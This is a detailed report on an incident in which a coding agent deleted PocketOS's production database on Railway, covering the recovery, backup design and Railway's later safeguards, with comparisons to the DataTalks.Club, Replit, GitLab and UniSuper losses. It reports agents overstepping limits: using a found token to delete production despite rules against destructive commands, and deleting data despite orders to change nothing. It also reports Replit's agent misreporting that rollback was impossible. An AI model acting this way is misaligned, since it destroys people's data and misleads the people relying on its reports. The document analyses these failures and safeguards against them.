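PocketOS could not simply restore a recent volume-level backup because, according to Abdelwahab, the endpoint "performed a cascading delete on the model". In this kind of software, a model is usually the program's description of one type of record, such as a volume or a backup; he does not mean the AI model. Railway presumably keeps a record of each backup with the location of its files. If deleting a volume's record also deletes the records of its backups, the dashboard has no backups to list, even if the files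 still exist.

According to Railway's *Backups* page, a customer restores a backup by opening the Backups tab of the service that uses the volume, finding the right date and clicking a button. If a backup's record is missing from the list, the customer cannot restore it, even if the backup itself still exists. PocketOS's list was empty, so it could not restore a backup this way.

It is unclear whether the files of those backups still existed. Railway makes volume-level backups using copy-on-write, in which a backup shares unchanged data with the volume instead of duplicating it. If 0.2 gigabytes of a 20-gigabyte database changes in a day, yesterday's backup needs about 0.2 gigabytes of its own and shares the other 19.8 with the live volume. This partly supports Crane's complaint that the backups were not really separate from the original. But many storage systems keep shared data until nothing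 uses it, so deleting the volume would not necessarily have destroyed the backups.

Railway keeps disaster backups offsite, so they could survive the deletion of both the volume and the volume-level backups. Each one has to contain the whole database because Railway may need it when the original storage no longer exists.

Abdelwahab says that Railway recovered the database, and later in the post he describes both kinds of backup, but he does not explicitly say that Railway used a disaster backup. He probably meant that it did, since he would otherwise have had little reason to mention disaster backups. But Cooper told Leib that Railway keeps "both user backups as well as disaster backups", and Railway's engineers might have been able to find a volume-level backup that had only disappeared from the dashboard. If they used one, the restored data could have been up to a day old if the backups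 were daily, or older if they were weekly. Railway has not published a schedule for its disaster backups.

### Two days of waiting for a short restoration

Cooper and Crane both told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes. Crane also told The Register, a technology news site, that it took less than an hour. These figures don't conflict, and they may have different end points. For example, the first could cover only the time Railway took to copy the data, while the second could also include the time PocketOS took to connect its software and check that it worked.

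The speed is believable, because a 50-gigabyte database would take about seven minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, leaving time to attach the new volume and start the database. Crane has not said how big his database was, but a small company's reservation records could easily be under 50 gigabytes.

The recovery took longer than either figure because both leave out the wait. If, as assumed earlier, the agent deleted the volume at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and Railway finished at 8 p.m. on Sunday, the recovery took 55 hours, and an hour of work would be less than 2% of that.

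Cooper told Decrypt that the ticket lapsed for more than 24 hours because a support engineer thought someone else at Railway was handling the case. This is embarrassing for a chief executive to admit, which is a reason to believe it. But if the lapse lasted about a day, roughly 30 hours of the 55-hour wait remain unexplained. "More than 24 hours" could mean nearly the whole weekend, though Cooper would then more naturally have said two days. He does not say when PocketOS opened the ticket or when someone noticed that nobody was working on it.

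The lapse fits Crane's complaint on Saturday that, after more than 30 hours, Railway had not given him "a yes/no" on whether it could recover the data. Cooper's account suggests that for much of that time nobody was looking into it. Crane had suggested that Railway either knew it could not recover the data and was working out how to tell him, or had no way to recover it and was scrambling to invent one. Both guesses were wrong, since Railway had a usable copy all along, but his complaint was fair. He spent Saturday rebuilding bookings by hand because nobody had told him that the originals might still exist.

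It is less clear what Railway did tell Crane. He accuses the company of "hedging" and puts "We're investigating" in quotation marks, so he may have received holding replies. If he did, PocketOS was waiting for the result of an investigation that had stalled. But he doesn't reproduce any such message, and the words may be his summary. Tom's Hardware writes that Railway's early messages indicated that it was unable to recover the database. Crane's post does not support this, because he complained that he had no answer either way.

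The lapsed ticket also does not explain why Cooper himself did not start a recovery sooner. Crane publicly alerted him and a colleague called Mahmoud, probably Abdelwahab, within ten minutes of the deletion. Crane's Saturday post includes Cooper's reply that the deletion shouldn't have been possible, so Cooper, Railway's chief executive, knew about it at least a day before the full recovery.

That makes Crane's later praise puzzling. In remarks quoted by Leib, Crane said Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out", which can't mean the moment Cooper found out about the deletion. Perhaps Cooper had assumed that his support team was dealing with it, and found out on Sunday that it wasn't. Cooper's post on Monday refers to the database incident "we saw yesterday", which suggests that Railway's leadership did not treat the case as an emergency until Sunday. Alternatively, Crane may simply have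 been generous to a company that had just returned his data and was discussing improvements with him.

The two dates given for Crane's announcement, Sunday 26 April and Monday 27 April, help narrow down when the wait ended. Midnight in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many websites use for dates, was 8 p.m. Eastern time, and midnight in Britain was 7 p.m. Eastern. If the Monday date came from either clock, Crane posted after 7 or 8 p.m. but before midnight on Sunday in New York, 54 to 59 hours after the assumed deletion. Railway may have finished a little earlier, since Crane announced the recovery after it had happened.

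### Whether PocketOS got back "all their data"

Crane's announcement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because he was repeating what Railway's chief executive, Cooper, had told him, perhaps before opening the recovered database himself. Tom's Hardware quotes him as writing that Cooper had "just DM'd me with update: They have recovered the data", referring to a private message on X. The article describes the data as restored "apparently in full" but doesn't cite a check.

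Crane's remarks to ABC News are better evidence, and they make a large gap in the recovered data very unlikely. He described the data as restored in an interview on Tuesday, when PocketOS had probably been using it for more than a day. If weeks of bookings had still been missing, clerks would have noticed on Monday morning. Crane had just complained about Railway to millions of people, so he would have had little reason to keep quiet about a second failure, even if relations had improved.

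The recovery may still have left a small gap, depending on the recovery point, which neither company has published. In the invented example, Dana Reyes phoned on Thursday to change her collection time and ask for a child seat, and a clerk assigned her a silver Toyota on Friday morning. If Railway's copy dated from 2 a.m. on Friday, the full recovery would restore the new time and the child seat but not the Toyota. A business that accepts 12 bookings a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, would also be missing the five or six made between 2 a.m. and the deletion at 1 p.m. Abdelwahab could describe that as "all their data" without anyone contradicting him, since the clerks might blame a handful of missing bookings on the weekend's confusion.

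The deletion had not touched Stripe's payment records, so PocketOS could have tested the claim by checking whether each payment from January to Friday afternoon had a matching reservation in the recovered database. If the payments up to 9 a.m. on Friday had matches and the later ones did not, the recovery point would be around nine. This test would miss bookings without an advance payment, but the time of the newest record in the database would also help date the recovery point. PocketOS could also have compared the number of rows in each table with an earlier count, if it had one. Crane may have run some of these checks privately, but neither he nor Railway has published a result.

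Crane later went through the incident in detail in *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, a write-up by ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling AI agents. He shares his screen and goes through his project rules, the agent's session log and the deletion event in Railway's dashboard. The write-up concentrates on the deletion and on safeguards, and gives no recovery point or row count for the restored database. It repeats that PocketOS's backups were inside the deleted volume, without mentioning Abdelwahab's different explanation.

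### The bookings entered over the weekend

The full recovery left PocketOS with two databases, neither complete. The recovered one went up to Friday at the latest. The interim one contained January's data and whatever PocketOS and the rental businesses had entered since the interim restoration, including new reservations and the bookings they had rebuilt by hand.

Suppose Reyes collected her car at eleven on Saturday and the clerk, who no longer had a record of the silver Toyota, gave her a blue Honda. The interim database then contains a rebuilt booking that shows the Honda out until Tuesday, while the recovered database contains her original booking, number 5112, with the Toyota reserved for her. If PocketOS only switched to the recovered database, a clerk on Monday would see the Honda listed as available when it was not on the lot, and the Toyota still reserved for Reyes when she had already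 taken the Honda. If PocketOS copied the interim bookings across without checking for duplicates, Reyes would have two reservations, and the software might charge her twice.

New reservations matter more, because they exist only in the interim database. The business that accepts 12 bookings a day would have taken about 24 over Saturday and Sunday. Dropping them would repeat Saturday's problem on a smaller scale, with renters arriving for cars when the system had no record of their reservations.

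A sensible operator would make the recovered database the main one and keep the interim database as a reference copy. It would then carry over the new reservations, match each rebuilt booking to its original, and add what had happened since, such as a handover or a different car. The new reservations might also need new numbers, because the interim system could have reused some from the recovered database.

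Crane, Cooper and Abdelwahab have not said whether or how PocketOS combined the two databases. A small company could have done it by hand on Sunday night or asked each rental business to re-enter its weekend bookings. Abdelwahab's phrase "all their data" can only refer to the database that the agent deleted on Friday, because Railway's copy of it could not contain what people typed into a different database on Saturday.

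### What Railway told customers before the outage

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted a production database with the same API command. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a service with two volumes attached at the same location, which stopped the database from starting. At about 20:40 UTC on 13 April, antjanlaban tried to fix this by deleting one of the volumes, but deleted the wrong one. antjanlaban told Railway that even a snapshot or backup "from your infrastructure" would be enough.

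A Railway employee called sam-a replied that the command "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". The employee quoted a similar warning from Railway's API documentation and explained that the 48-hour window in the documentation on volumes applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The reply did not mention disaster backups, although antjanlaban had more or less asked for them. Nobody posted again, and Railway's system later marked the thread as solved.

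antjanlaban had posted the same request in a second thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, and marked that one solved without a public reply. Perhaps Railway had recovered the data privately. More likely, antjanlaban was closing a duplicate, because sam-a had complained about duplicate threads.

The reply also makes Cooper's first reaction look odd. He told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but his support staff had recently explained to a paying customer how it could happen.

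*Data recovery request for project talented-blessing (dab15672-ba39-4628-9ee4-9b3258156be3)* (grygoriiperkhun9075, 2026), which probably also dates from before the outage, is a request for any snapshot from before 12 March, made after a subscription had lapsed and the project's files had disappeared. Another employee mentioned the 48-hour grace period and added, more bluntly, "we do not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes." This is very hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's later statement that Railway keeps disaster backups regardless of what the customer sets up. The employee may have meant only backups that customers can use, or may not have known about the others.

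Neither employee would have found the mistake by reading Railway's documentation. Crane quotes the line about wiping a volume, so it was already on the *Backups* page in April. That page covers the copies that customers schedule and restore themselves, and it does not mention disaster backups. A customer who read the documentation carefully in April would have concluded that nobody could undo a deletion made through the API, which turned out to be false for PocketOS.

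If Railway kept disaster backups for every customer, as Abdelwahab's wording implies, it should have had a copy of antjanlaban's volume too. Railway may have reserved such copies for its own emergencies and made an exception for PocketOS after Crane's post spread. Or sam-a may not have known that recovery was possible, in which case the outcome depended on who answered the ticket. There may also have been no usable copy of that volume. In all of these cases, a customer could not have relied on a disaster backup before 24 April.

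### Requests after the outage

Customers learned from Abdelwahab's post that disaster backups existed, and at least one soon asked for a backup. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad (2026) described running a command that erased the tables inside a live database but left the volume in place. The database held the booking, customer and financial records of a business that taught science to children in Atlantic Canada. docrocket-mad cited the PocketOS recovery and asked Railway to check for a disaster backup of this database too.

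Someone without an employee label turned the request down, saying that deleting a volume is an "infrastructure level event", for which Railway keeps safeguards, whereas docrocket-mad had run an ordinary command inside a working database. The reply added, correctly, that Railway could not reverse individual commands. But an offsite copy made the night before would still have contained the tables, however they were erased, and Railway could in principle have restored it beside the damaged database. The refusal therefore looks more like a rule about when Railway uses its copies than a technical limit. docrocket-mad accepted the distinction but remarked that the blog post "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does".

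Railway's automated support replies denied that such copies existed. In *Databases lost*, a bot told a customer that Railway kept no internal snapshots unless the customer had turned on volume backups. In *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart*, a bot again said there were no internal snapshots, this time to a customer who had lost about a day of data around a Railway outage on 19 and 20 May. An outage of Railway's own platform is much closer to the emergencies Abdelwahab lists than a customer's mistaken deletion is.

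The bots' answers are weak evidence of what Railway stores. In *Databases lost*, the bot called the data unrecoverable, but a person looked at the account four days later and found that restarting the service seemed to have solved the problem. Still, a customer seeking help would probably have met the bot first, and would have needed to know about disaster backups already to question its answer. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper has said how long Railway keeps these copies or how a customer can ask for one.

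## Later reviews of the backups and the changes made

After Railway completed the full recovery, reviewers asked why PocketOS had needed rescuing. For two days, the newest copy it could restore by itself was three months old. Crane blames his suppliers for this, while backup specialists and many developers blame him. Crane's case is weaker than the specialists' on the backup but stronger on the token.

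### The missing backup

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane makes three main charges against Railway: its tokens granted too much access, its API deleted a production volume without requiring confirmation, and its backups disappeared along with the volume. Railway effectively conceded the charge about confirmation by changing the API within days, and Abdelwahab partly conceded the one about tokens.

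A customer had raised the third problem on Railway's forum some months before the outage, probably in late 2025. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny described often wiping test volumes and dreading wiping production by accident "only to discover backups are gone too". The thread helps Crane because it suggests that the design was a known hazard, but it also hurts him because another customer had spotted the hazard and asked about it.

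W. Curtis Preston, known as Mr. Backup, devoted an episode of his podcast, The Backup Wrap-Up, to the deletion. The episode notes call it "a backup story, not an AI story" and tell listeners that they, not their vendors, are responsible for their data. Preston and his co-host recommend the 3-2-1 rule of keeping three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site.

PocketOS may have technically satisfied that rule, since it had the production database, the volume-level backups and the three-month-old copy, which could have been outside Railway. But the rule doesn't limit the age of a copy, and the age of the last copy hurt the rental businesses.

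According to the notes, PocketOS had also "almost certainly" never tested a recovery, but this is a guess. An ordinary test might not have revealed the flaw. If Crane had run one in March by restoring the previous night's volume-level backup, it would have worked because the volume still existed, and he would have felt safer. To discover the flaw, he would have had to delete a test volume and then look for its backups.

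A nightly export to storage outside Railway, which PocketOS could have set up on its own, would have helped far more. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for its own storage, according to its Postgres guide, written after the outage, and outside storage need not cost much more. If PocketOS's database was 50 gigabytes, 30 nightly copies would total 1,500 gigabytes and cost $22.50 a month at Railway's price, or less with compression. With a copy from 2 a.m. on Friday, PocketOS would have lost about 11 hours of records instead of three months, and Crane could have started restoring it that afternoon without waiting for anyone.

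Many small companies don't keep a backup with a second provider, for understandable reasons. In *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, document8n asked on Railway's forum how to avoid what had happened to PocketOS. Another user suggested exporting the database to a different company's storage. document8n objected to needing "an additional backend provider to backup my backend provider" and leaned towards a storage bucket in the same Railway project. A reply apparently from Railway's staff advised keeping an offsite copy of anything important, because a bucket in the same project isn't a real backup if something takes down the whole project.

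Railway's Postgres guide is inconsistent about offsite backups. It says an offsite copy survives "anything happening to the project", but its instructions put the bucket in that same project. The guide also mentions storage outside Railway, which a company in PocketOS's position would need because an account token can reach everything its owner has on Railway.

Crane has essentially said that he trusted his suppliers on the backup. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News, according to Leib. That explains the mistake but does little to reduce his blame, because he had not acted on the warning in Railway's documentation.

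Crane concedes more about the token. His post says PocketOS would never have stored it had the company known what it could do, which amounts to admitting that it should not have been in that file. Preston's notes identify the file as plain-text YAML, a common format for settings, and recommend a secrets manager, a program that stores passwords and releases them only to approved users. That would probably have stopped this agent, which found the token by reading files. But Railway did not offer domain-only tokens, so Crane could only partly follow the advice to grant the least access possible.

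### The case against Cursor

Crane also accuses Cursor of advertising protection that it did not provide. He quotes its documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. A request to delete a production volume is such a command. Crane also says that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which should restrict an agent to reading until a person approves its plan. In that case, the agent had deleted files after its user told it to run nothing.

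PocketOS also had written rules for the agent, including a ban on running destructive commands unless asked. A model reads such rules as part of its input and can fail to follow them. Crane concludes that companies must enforce limits in the token system and the API, where they apply whatever the model decides. He is right, though the same argument counts against relying on written rules when an agent can access a powerful token.

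Crane's account leaves out whether a person had to approve the agent's commands before they ran. If PocketOS required approval and Cursor ran the deletion anyway, Cursor's failure was severe. If PocketOS had switched approval off, it had given up one of the protections Crane says he was sold. ServiceNow's write-up says the agent worked far faster than Crane could review, which hints that approval was off.

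Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had publicly addressed its part in the deletion when Tom's Hardware reported the full recovery. Unlike Railway, Cursor had not publicly answered Crane's charges against it.

### The on-screen walkthrough in Las Vegas

In early May Crane travelled to Las Vegas for ServiceNow's annual conference, where Sean Regan of ServiceNow interviewed him and recorded him going through his files. A post on ServiceNow's forum, *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, presents the interview as a "blameless postmortem", a review meant to find causes without assigning blame.

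The recording is better evidence than the agent's "confession" in Crane's Saturday post, because a session log shows what the agent did and not just what it wrote when asked. Regan pressed Crane on whether the confession came from the original session or a new one. A new session would have had no record of the first unless someone supplied it. ServiceNow's write-up reports the question but not the answer, which it leaves to the video.

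*Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a report for Fortune, describes ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, telling the story of the outage to 25,000 people on 5 May. He was promoting AI Control Tower, software for supervising AI agents, which ServiceNow offered free for a year. In the story as Lichtenberg relates it, the customer records, the reservations and every backup are gone, although Railway had recovered them nine days before the speech. The article also misnames PocketOS as "Rabbit OS".

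On stage, ServiceNow demonstrated a "kill switch" that revokes an agent's permissions when someone presses a button. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent did the damage with one request in nine seconds. Other parts of the product check what agents are allowed to do, but they can block only requests that pass through ServiceNow's systems, and PocketOS's agent contacted Railway directly.

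The write-up's technical advice is still sound. It recommends tokens with narrow permissions, confirmation before destructive commands and delayed deletion. A hosting company can build all three into its API, and Railway added delayed deletion to its own.

### Railway's changes, tested against April

In August 2025, Railway introduced the 48-hour soft delete for volumes and told customers that deletion had previously been final (Railway, 2025). The API still deleted volumes immediately for the next eight months. In *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, Railway said it had extended the soft delete to the API because of the agent's deletion.

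If this change had been in place on 24 April, the agent could still have sent its request, and the database would presumably still have gone offline. But Crane knew about the deletion within ten minutes and could have restored the volume from the dashboard or from the link that Railway emails to customers. PocketOS might have been running again within the hour, and the restored data would have included everything up to the deletion. In the invented example, Dana Reyes would have collected the silver Toyota on Saturday with the child seat fitted.

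The customer still has to act within the 48-hour grace period. If the agent deleted the volume at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, as assumed earlier, the period would have ended at 1 p.m. on Sunday, seven hours before the assumed time of the full recovery. If Crane had left the matter to Railway's support team, the lapsed ticket could have used up much of that time.

Abdelwahab's second change also delays the deletion of volume-level backups. On its own, it would have left PocketOS's backups in the dashboard on Friday afternoon. If PocketOS made daily backups, it could have restored one no more than a day old. A rental business that takes 12 bookings a day would then have been missing at most 12 bookings instead of 1,080. With the soft delete also in place, the backups matter mainly if the volume itself is damaged.

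Railway staff made a stronger promise in their reply to document8n, saying that the company was separating backups from volumes so that a deletion "can't take them with it". In early December 2026, Railway's *Backups* page still carried a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway may not have finished the work, or the change may protect backups when a volume is deleted but not when its contents are wiped. It is safer for customers to assume that the warning still applies.

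The third change was a promise to review how customers choose tokens. By August, Railway was telling customers in its API instructions to pick the narrowest token that does the job, which is clearer than a bare list of types. In November, Railway announced in *Changelog #0315* (2026) that a workspace's administrators could see and revoke every workspace token. Previously, only a token's creator could. PocketOS's token was an account token, not a workspace token, so this change would probably not have made it visible to administrators.

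Better labels would probably not have prevented the deletion either, because a token for managing the domains of live services needed access to production. A token that could only change domains would have stopped the agent's request, but Railway does not appear to have introduced one by December 2026.

Abdelwahab's post describes two other protections that are less relevant than they sound. Railway's Guardrails feature, which Cooper had previewed on X the day after the full recovery, had two policies at the time. They let administrators stop other team members from creating public web addresses or opening public network connections, and neither concerned deletion. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, a connection for AI agents that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". However, an agent with access to the MCP server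 could still use a powerful token that it found in a file.

The table applies the changes, and two of Crane's own proposals, to the events of April.

| Measure | Would the agent have taken the database offline? | Likely recovery time | Records missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delete through the API | Yes | About an hour, if Crane acted at once | None |
| Delayed deletion of backups, without the soft delete | Yes | Probably a few hours | Up to a day's, with daily backups |
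| Clearer choice of tokens | Probably | As in April | As in April |
| Crane's proposal: tokens limited to one type of action | No | No outage | None |
| Crane's proposal: confirmation by a person | No, if the person refused | No outage | None |

Railway had a reason to prefer delayed deletion to confirmation, because customers' scripts create and delete volumes automatically and would be much less useful if they had to wait for somebody to answer a text message. With a soft delete, the scripts run as before and the owner can reverse the deletion, though a case like PocketOS's would still cause a short outage. Railway could have met Crane's demand with little disruption to the scripts by requiring confirmation only for production volumes, which should rarely be deleted automatically.

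Crane also wanted hosting companies to publish deadlines for recovery. Abdelwahab's post sets none, although slow support caused much of PocketOS's two-day wait. The soft delete lets customers recover data without waiting for support, but only for the kind of loss it covers.

### Losses that the soft delete does not cover

docrocket-mad's database shows how narrow that protection is. In Postgres, a schema is a named group of tables, and the command that erased this one, DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, removes the group, everything in it and anything elsewhere that depends on it. The volume was untouched, so a soft delete had nothing to restore, and the support thread turned down the request for a disaster backup on the same ground.

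docrocket-mad had copied the database's files before restarting anything, and was trying to rebuild the data from the write-ahead log, the running record that Postgres keeps of changes. The thread closed before any result. docrocket-mad suggested that Railway add a default safeguard against such commands, set up exports automatically, or warn customers more clearly.

Volume-level backups cover this kind of loss, but docrocket-mad had none to restore. A customer needs both soft delete, to recover a deleted volume, and backups, to recover damaged contents.

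On 15 May Railway announced point-in-time recovery as a further option for Postgres. It continuously saves the write-ahead log to a storage bucket, so the customer can restore the database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. But the customer has to turn the feature on beforehand, and Railway's Postgres guide says that only offsite exports survive the deletion of the project or volume.

muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported accidentally replacing a Postgres volume on 7 May, after Railway had extended the soft delete to the API. According to the reply, if the old volume had been deleted, it could be restored within 48 hours through a link in the customer's email, but if it had been wiped, there was "unfortunately no path forward". The two actions are easy to confuse in a hurry.

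### PocketOS after the recovery

ServiceNow's write-up says that after an incident a company should be able to show, on screen, that the same behaviour would now "hit a wall". Crane showed Regan what he had changed, but the write-up doesn't describe the changes. PocketOS seems to have published no account of its new arrangements, so its customers have no public evidence that it now keeps a recent copy of its data outside Railway, the change that would protect them most.

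Crane's opinion of Railway improved quickly. On Saturday he was urging readers to reconsider using it. After hearing that Railway had recovered the data, he wrote that he had "always LOVED the service stack and tooling" and wanted to work with the company on improvements. Cooper confirmed to ABC News that they were working together. In early May Crane opened his Railway dashboard for ServiceNow, which suggests that PocketOS was still a customer, though it may have kept the account while moving elsewhere. There is no clear public record of where PocketOS has hosted its software since.

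If PocketOS was still on Railway on 19 May, it almost certainly went down again. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account that day, which took Railway's dashboard, API and part of its network offline. Programs on Railway's other servers kept running, but the network soon lost the information it needed to find them. At the worst point, nobody could reach any customer's software on Railway. The outage lasted about eight hours, from 6:20 p.m. Eastern time until after 2 a.m., though Railway was carrying traffic again by about 9:40 p.m.

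That would have left a rental business without a working system at its counter on Tuesday evening, or from mid-afternoon on the West Coast. PocketOS does not appear to have commented on it publicly. The records would have been intact this time, so the remedy was to wait for service to return. InfoQ (2026) points out that customers could not reach their database backups during the outage either, because access required the dashboard or the API. With a nightly export stored elsewhere, PocketOS could at least have sent each business a list of Wednesday's collections.

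The old token would have stopped working by October if PocketOS had not already revoked it. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, reports that Railway disclosed a possible intrusion on 21 October and invalidated the API and project tokens created before it. Datta writes for Prisma, which competes with Railway for customers, but he says customers don't need to leave Railway to recover. The intruder may have read customers' environment variables, the settings where programs often store passwords. Railway instructs customers in its Postgres guide to store the keys to their exported backups there too, so someone who obtained those settings might have been able to reach both a database and its backup. No public evidence connects PocketOS with the intrusion.

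On the Saturday of the outage, Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. No lawsuit or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026, and no rental business is known to have brought a claim against PocketOS. The full recovery had removed the largest loss, and what remained was a weekend of manual work and any rentals the businesses missed. PocketOS and Railway may have settled privately, but Crane's tone towards Railway had changed, so it is at least as likely that he dropped the matter.

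## How other companies recovered from similar losses

Eight weeks before the PocketOS deletion, another coding agent deleted a different company's live database and its backups. The cloud provider restored the data from a copy the customer could not see, so Railway's recovery of the PocketOS data was less unusual than it looked. It was more unusual that PocketOS went live on a three-month-old backup and waited two days for a short repair.

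### Copies held by the provider

The earlier database belonged to DataTalks.Club, a community founded by Alexey Grigorev that teaches data skills online. Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, puts the community at more than 100,000 learners. Its course platform ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards.

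*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how Grigorev lost a production database. On 26 February 2026, he was moving a different website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources and records what it has built in a "state file". He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of his existing servers and began to build duplicates.

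He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent instead replaced the new file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. It then ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes everything the file lists.

Grigorev saw the command before it ran and allowed it because he thought it would delete only the duplicates. So Crane's proposal that a person confirm each deletion might not have saved this database. AWS also had a setting that blocks the deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off, but Grigorev enabled it only after the deletion.

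Every night at 2 a.m., AWS had been making a snapshot, a copy of the database at one moment. When Grigorev looked for one at about 11 p.m., the list was empty. A log showed that AWS had made the latest snapshot on schedule, but he couldn't open the snapshot. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that promised a reply within an hour, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS replied in about 40 minutes. It had deleted the database and all the snapshots, as the deletion request instructed, but its staff had found one snapshot on their side. The snapshot didn't appear in his account until they restored it on Friday evening, about 23 hours after the deletion.

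According to Grigorev, AWS restored a snapshot that he could not see. Fortune (2026) also credits AWS support with helping him, though its report draws on what he wrote. He had little reason to invent the help, since he blames himself for the loss and now pays AWS more. He doesn't explain why AWS still had the snapshot.

Grigorev writes that AWS "restored everything", but he gives no recovery point. One table had 1,943,200 rows, which rules out a large loss. If the snapshot was Thursday's, it was 21 hours old when the agent deleted the database, and any homework students submitted during the day would be missing. Abdelwahab's phrase "all their data" doesn't specify a recovery point for PocketOS either.

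Eight days after the restoration, the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reported in an AI-generated summary that Grigorev had "lost 2.5 years of data", although he had only lost access to it for a day.

In July 2025, a Replit customer lost data and had good reason to think the backup copy was gone too, though he could still reach it. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. The customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using it to build an app. SaaStr writes that the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles, despite repeated orders to change nothing. At the time, Replit apps used a single database for both testing and live data, so the agent did not need to find a token or switch environments.

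Lemkin asked the agent whether he could roll the database back. It replied that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that on 19 July, the day after the deletion, he posted that the rollback had worked. Replit saves checkpoints as an app develops, and according to Neon, which supplies the database technology, each one captures the data as well as the code, so Lemkin could recover the database with a feature Replit already had.

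The Stack, a technology news site, mocked Lemkin for believing the agent. That is a little harsh, because the agent was Replit's own product and a customer could reasonably expect it to describe Replit's capabilities correctly. Lemkin told Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, that he would now challenge such an answer. Railway's support bots gave customers similarly confident answers about internal snapshots.

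Replit has since separated the two databases and given its agent access to the company's documentation. It now offers point-in-time restores for live databases, with seven days of history on one paid plan, according to its *Data recovery* page.

Lemkin's app was still being built, so no customers were waiting for it. SaaStr refers to its "eventual successful data recovery" and mentions no lasting loss. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records "significant data loss", and the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the loss permanent.

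### Copies the companies made themselves

GitLab, which stores and manages source code for software developers, lost a production database to human error on 31 January 2017. Its engineers were repairing a standby database that had fallen behind the main one. One of them meant to empty the standby's data directory but emptied the main database's instead. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone.

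GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why the usual remedies failed:

- GitLab exported the database every day to storage at Amazon, but the storage was empty. The export program was too old for the database and stopped with an error each time. It sent warnings by email, which the receiving server rejected.
- Microsoft's cloud, where GitLab ran, offered snapshots of whole disks. GitLab had not turned them on for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough.
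- The standby could not take over, since the engineers had already wiped it as part of the repair.

GitLab still had a snapshot that an engineer had taken about six hours earlier to put fresh data into the staging environment. GitLab also made such snapshots automatically, but the latest of those was almost a day old. Its staging environment happened to contain the best copy of its production data, whereas at PocketOS an agent working in staging destroyed production.

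GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours. Copying the data took nearly all of that time because the staging servers had cheap disks limited to about 60 megabits per second. The engineers must therefore have decided quickly to use the snapshot. Even on those disks, copying a 50-gigabyte database, the size assumed earlier for PocketOS, would have taken under two hours.

GitLab permanently lost everything users had added to the database in the six hours after the snapshot. It estimated that this affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The source code was in separate storage, and GitLab used it to recreate the missing projects "in their most basic form", without their discussions or proposed changes. PocketOS similarly rebuilt bookings from Stripe and calendars, which could also show that a booking had existed without containing all of its details.

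GitLab also addressed two risks of putting an old copy into service, both of which applied to PocketOS's January data. It raised the database's counters by 100,000 so that new records could not reuse the numbers of lost ones. It restored webhooks, the automatic messages GitLab sends to other systems, separately because GitLab removes them from the staging copy so that tests can't trigger them by accident.

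GitLab admitted that it had not tested its backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. One test would have shown that the backup storage was empty. Grigorev now has a program that restores his latest backup to a new database every night and counts the rows in a table. This test would have caught GitLab's failure but not his own, because his snapshots were fine until the agent deleted them.

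UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, had better backups but much more to repair. In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted the private cloud on which the fund ran many of its systems. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google staff had left a field blank in an internal tool when they set up the private cloud in early 2023. Google's software filled the blank with a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. It sent no warning because it warned customers only about deletions they had requested.

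UniSuper had duplicated its systems in two locations, but the deletion covered both, much as PocketOS's volume-level backups went with the volume.

UniSuper appears to have recovered using backups both at Google and at another provider. The case is often cited as proof that a company needs backups with a second provider, and *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2024) argues that UniSuper would otherwise have lost all its data at Google. In a joint statement on 8 May (UniSuper, 2024), the chief executives of both companies said that copies at another provider had limited the loss and helped the restoration. Google Cloud later wrote that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, had also survived and been "instrumental". Google has an obvious interest in that version, but UniSuper links to it as a clarification of the joint statement,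 so it presumably accepts it. Neither company has said how much of the data came from each set of backups.

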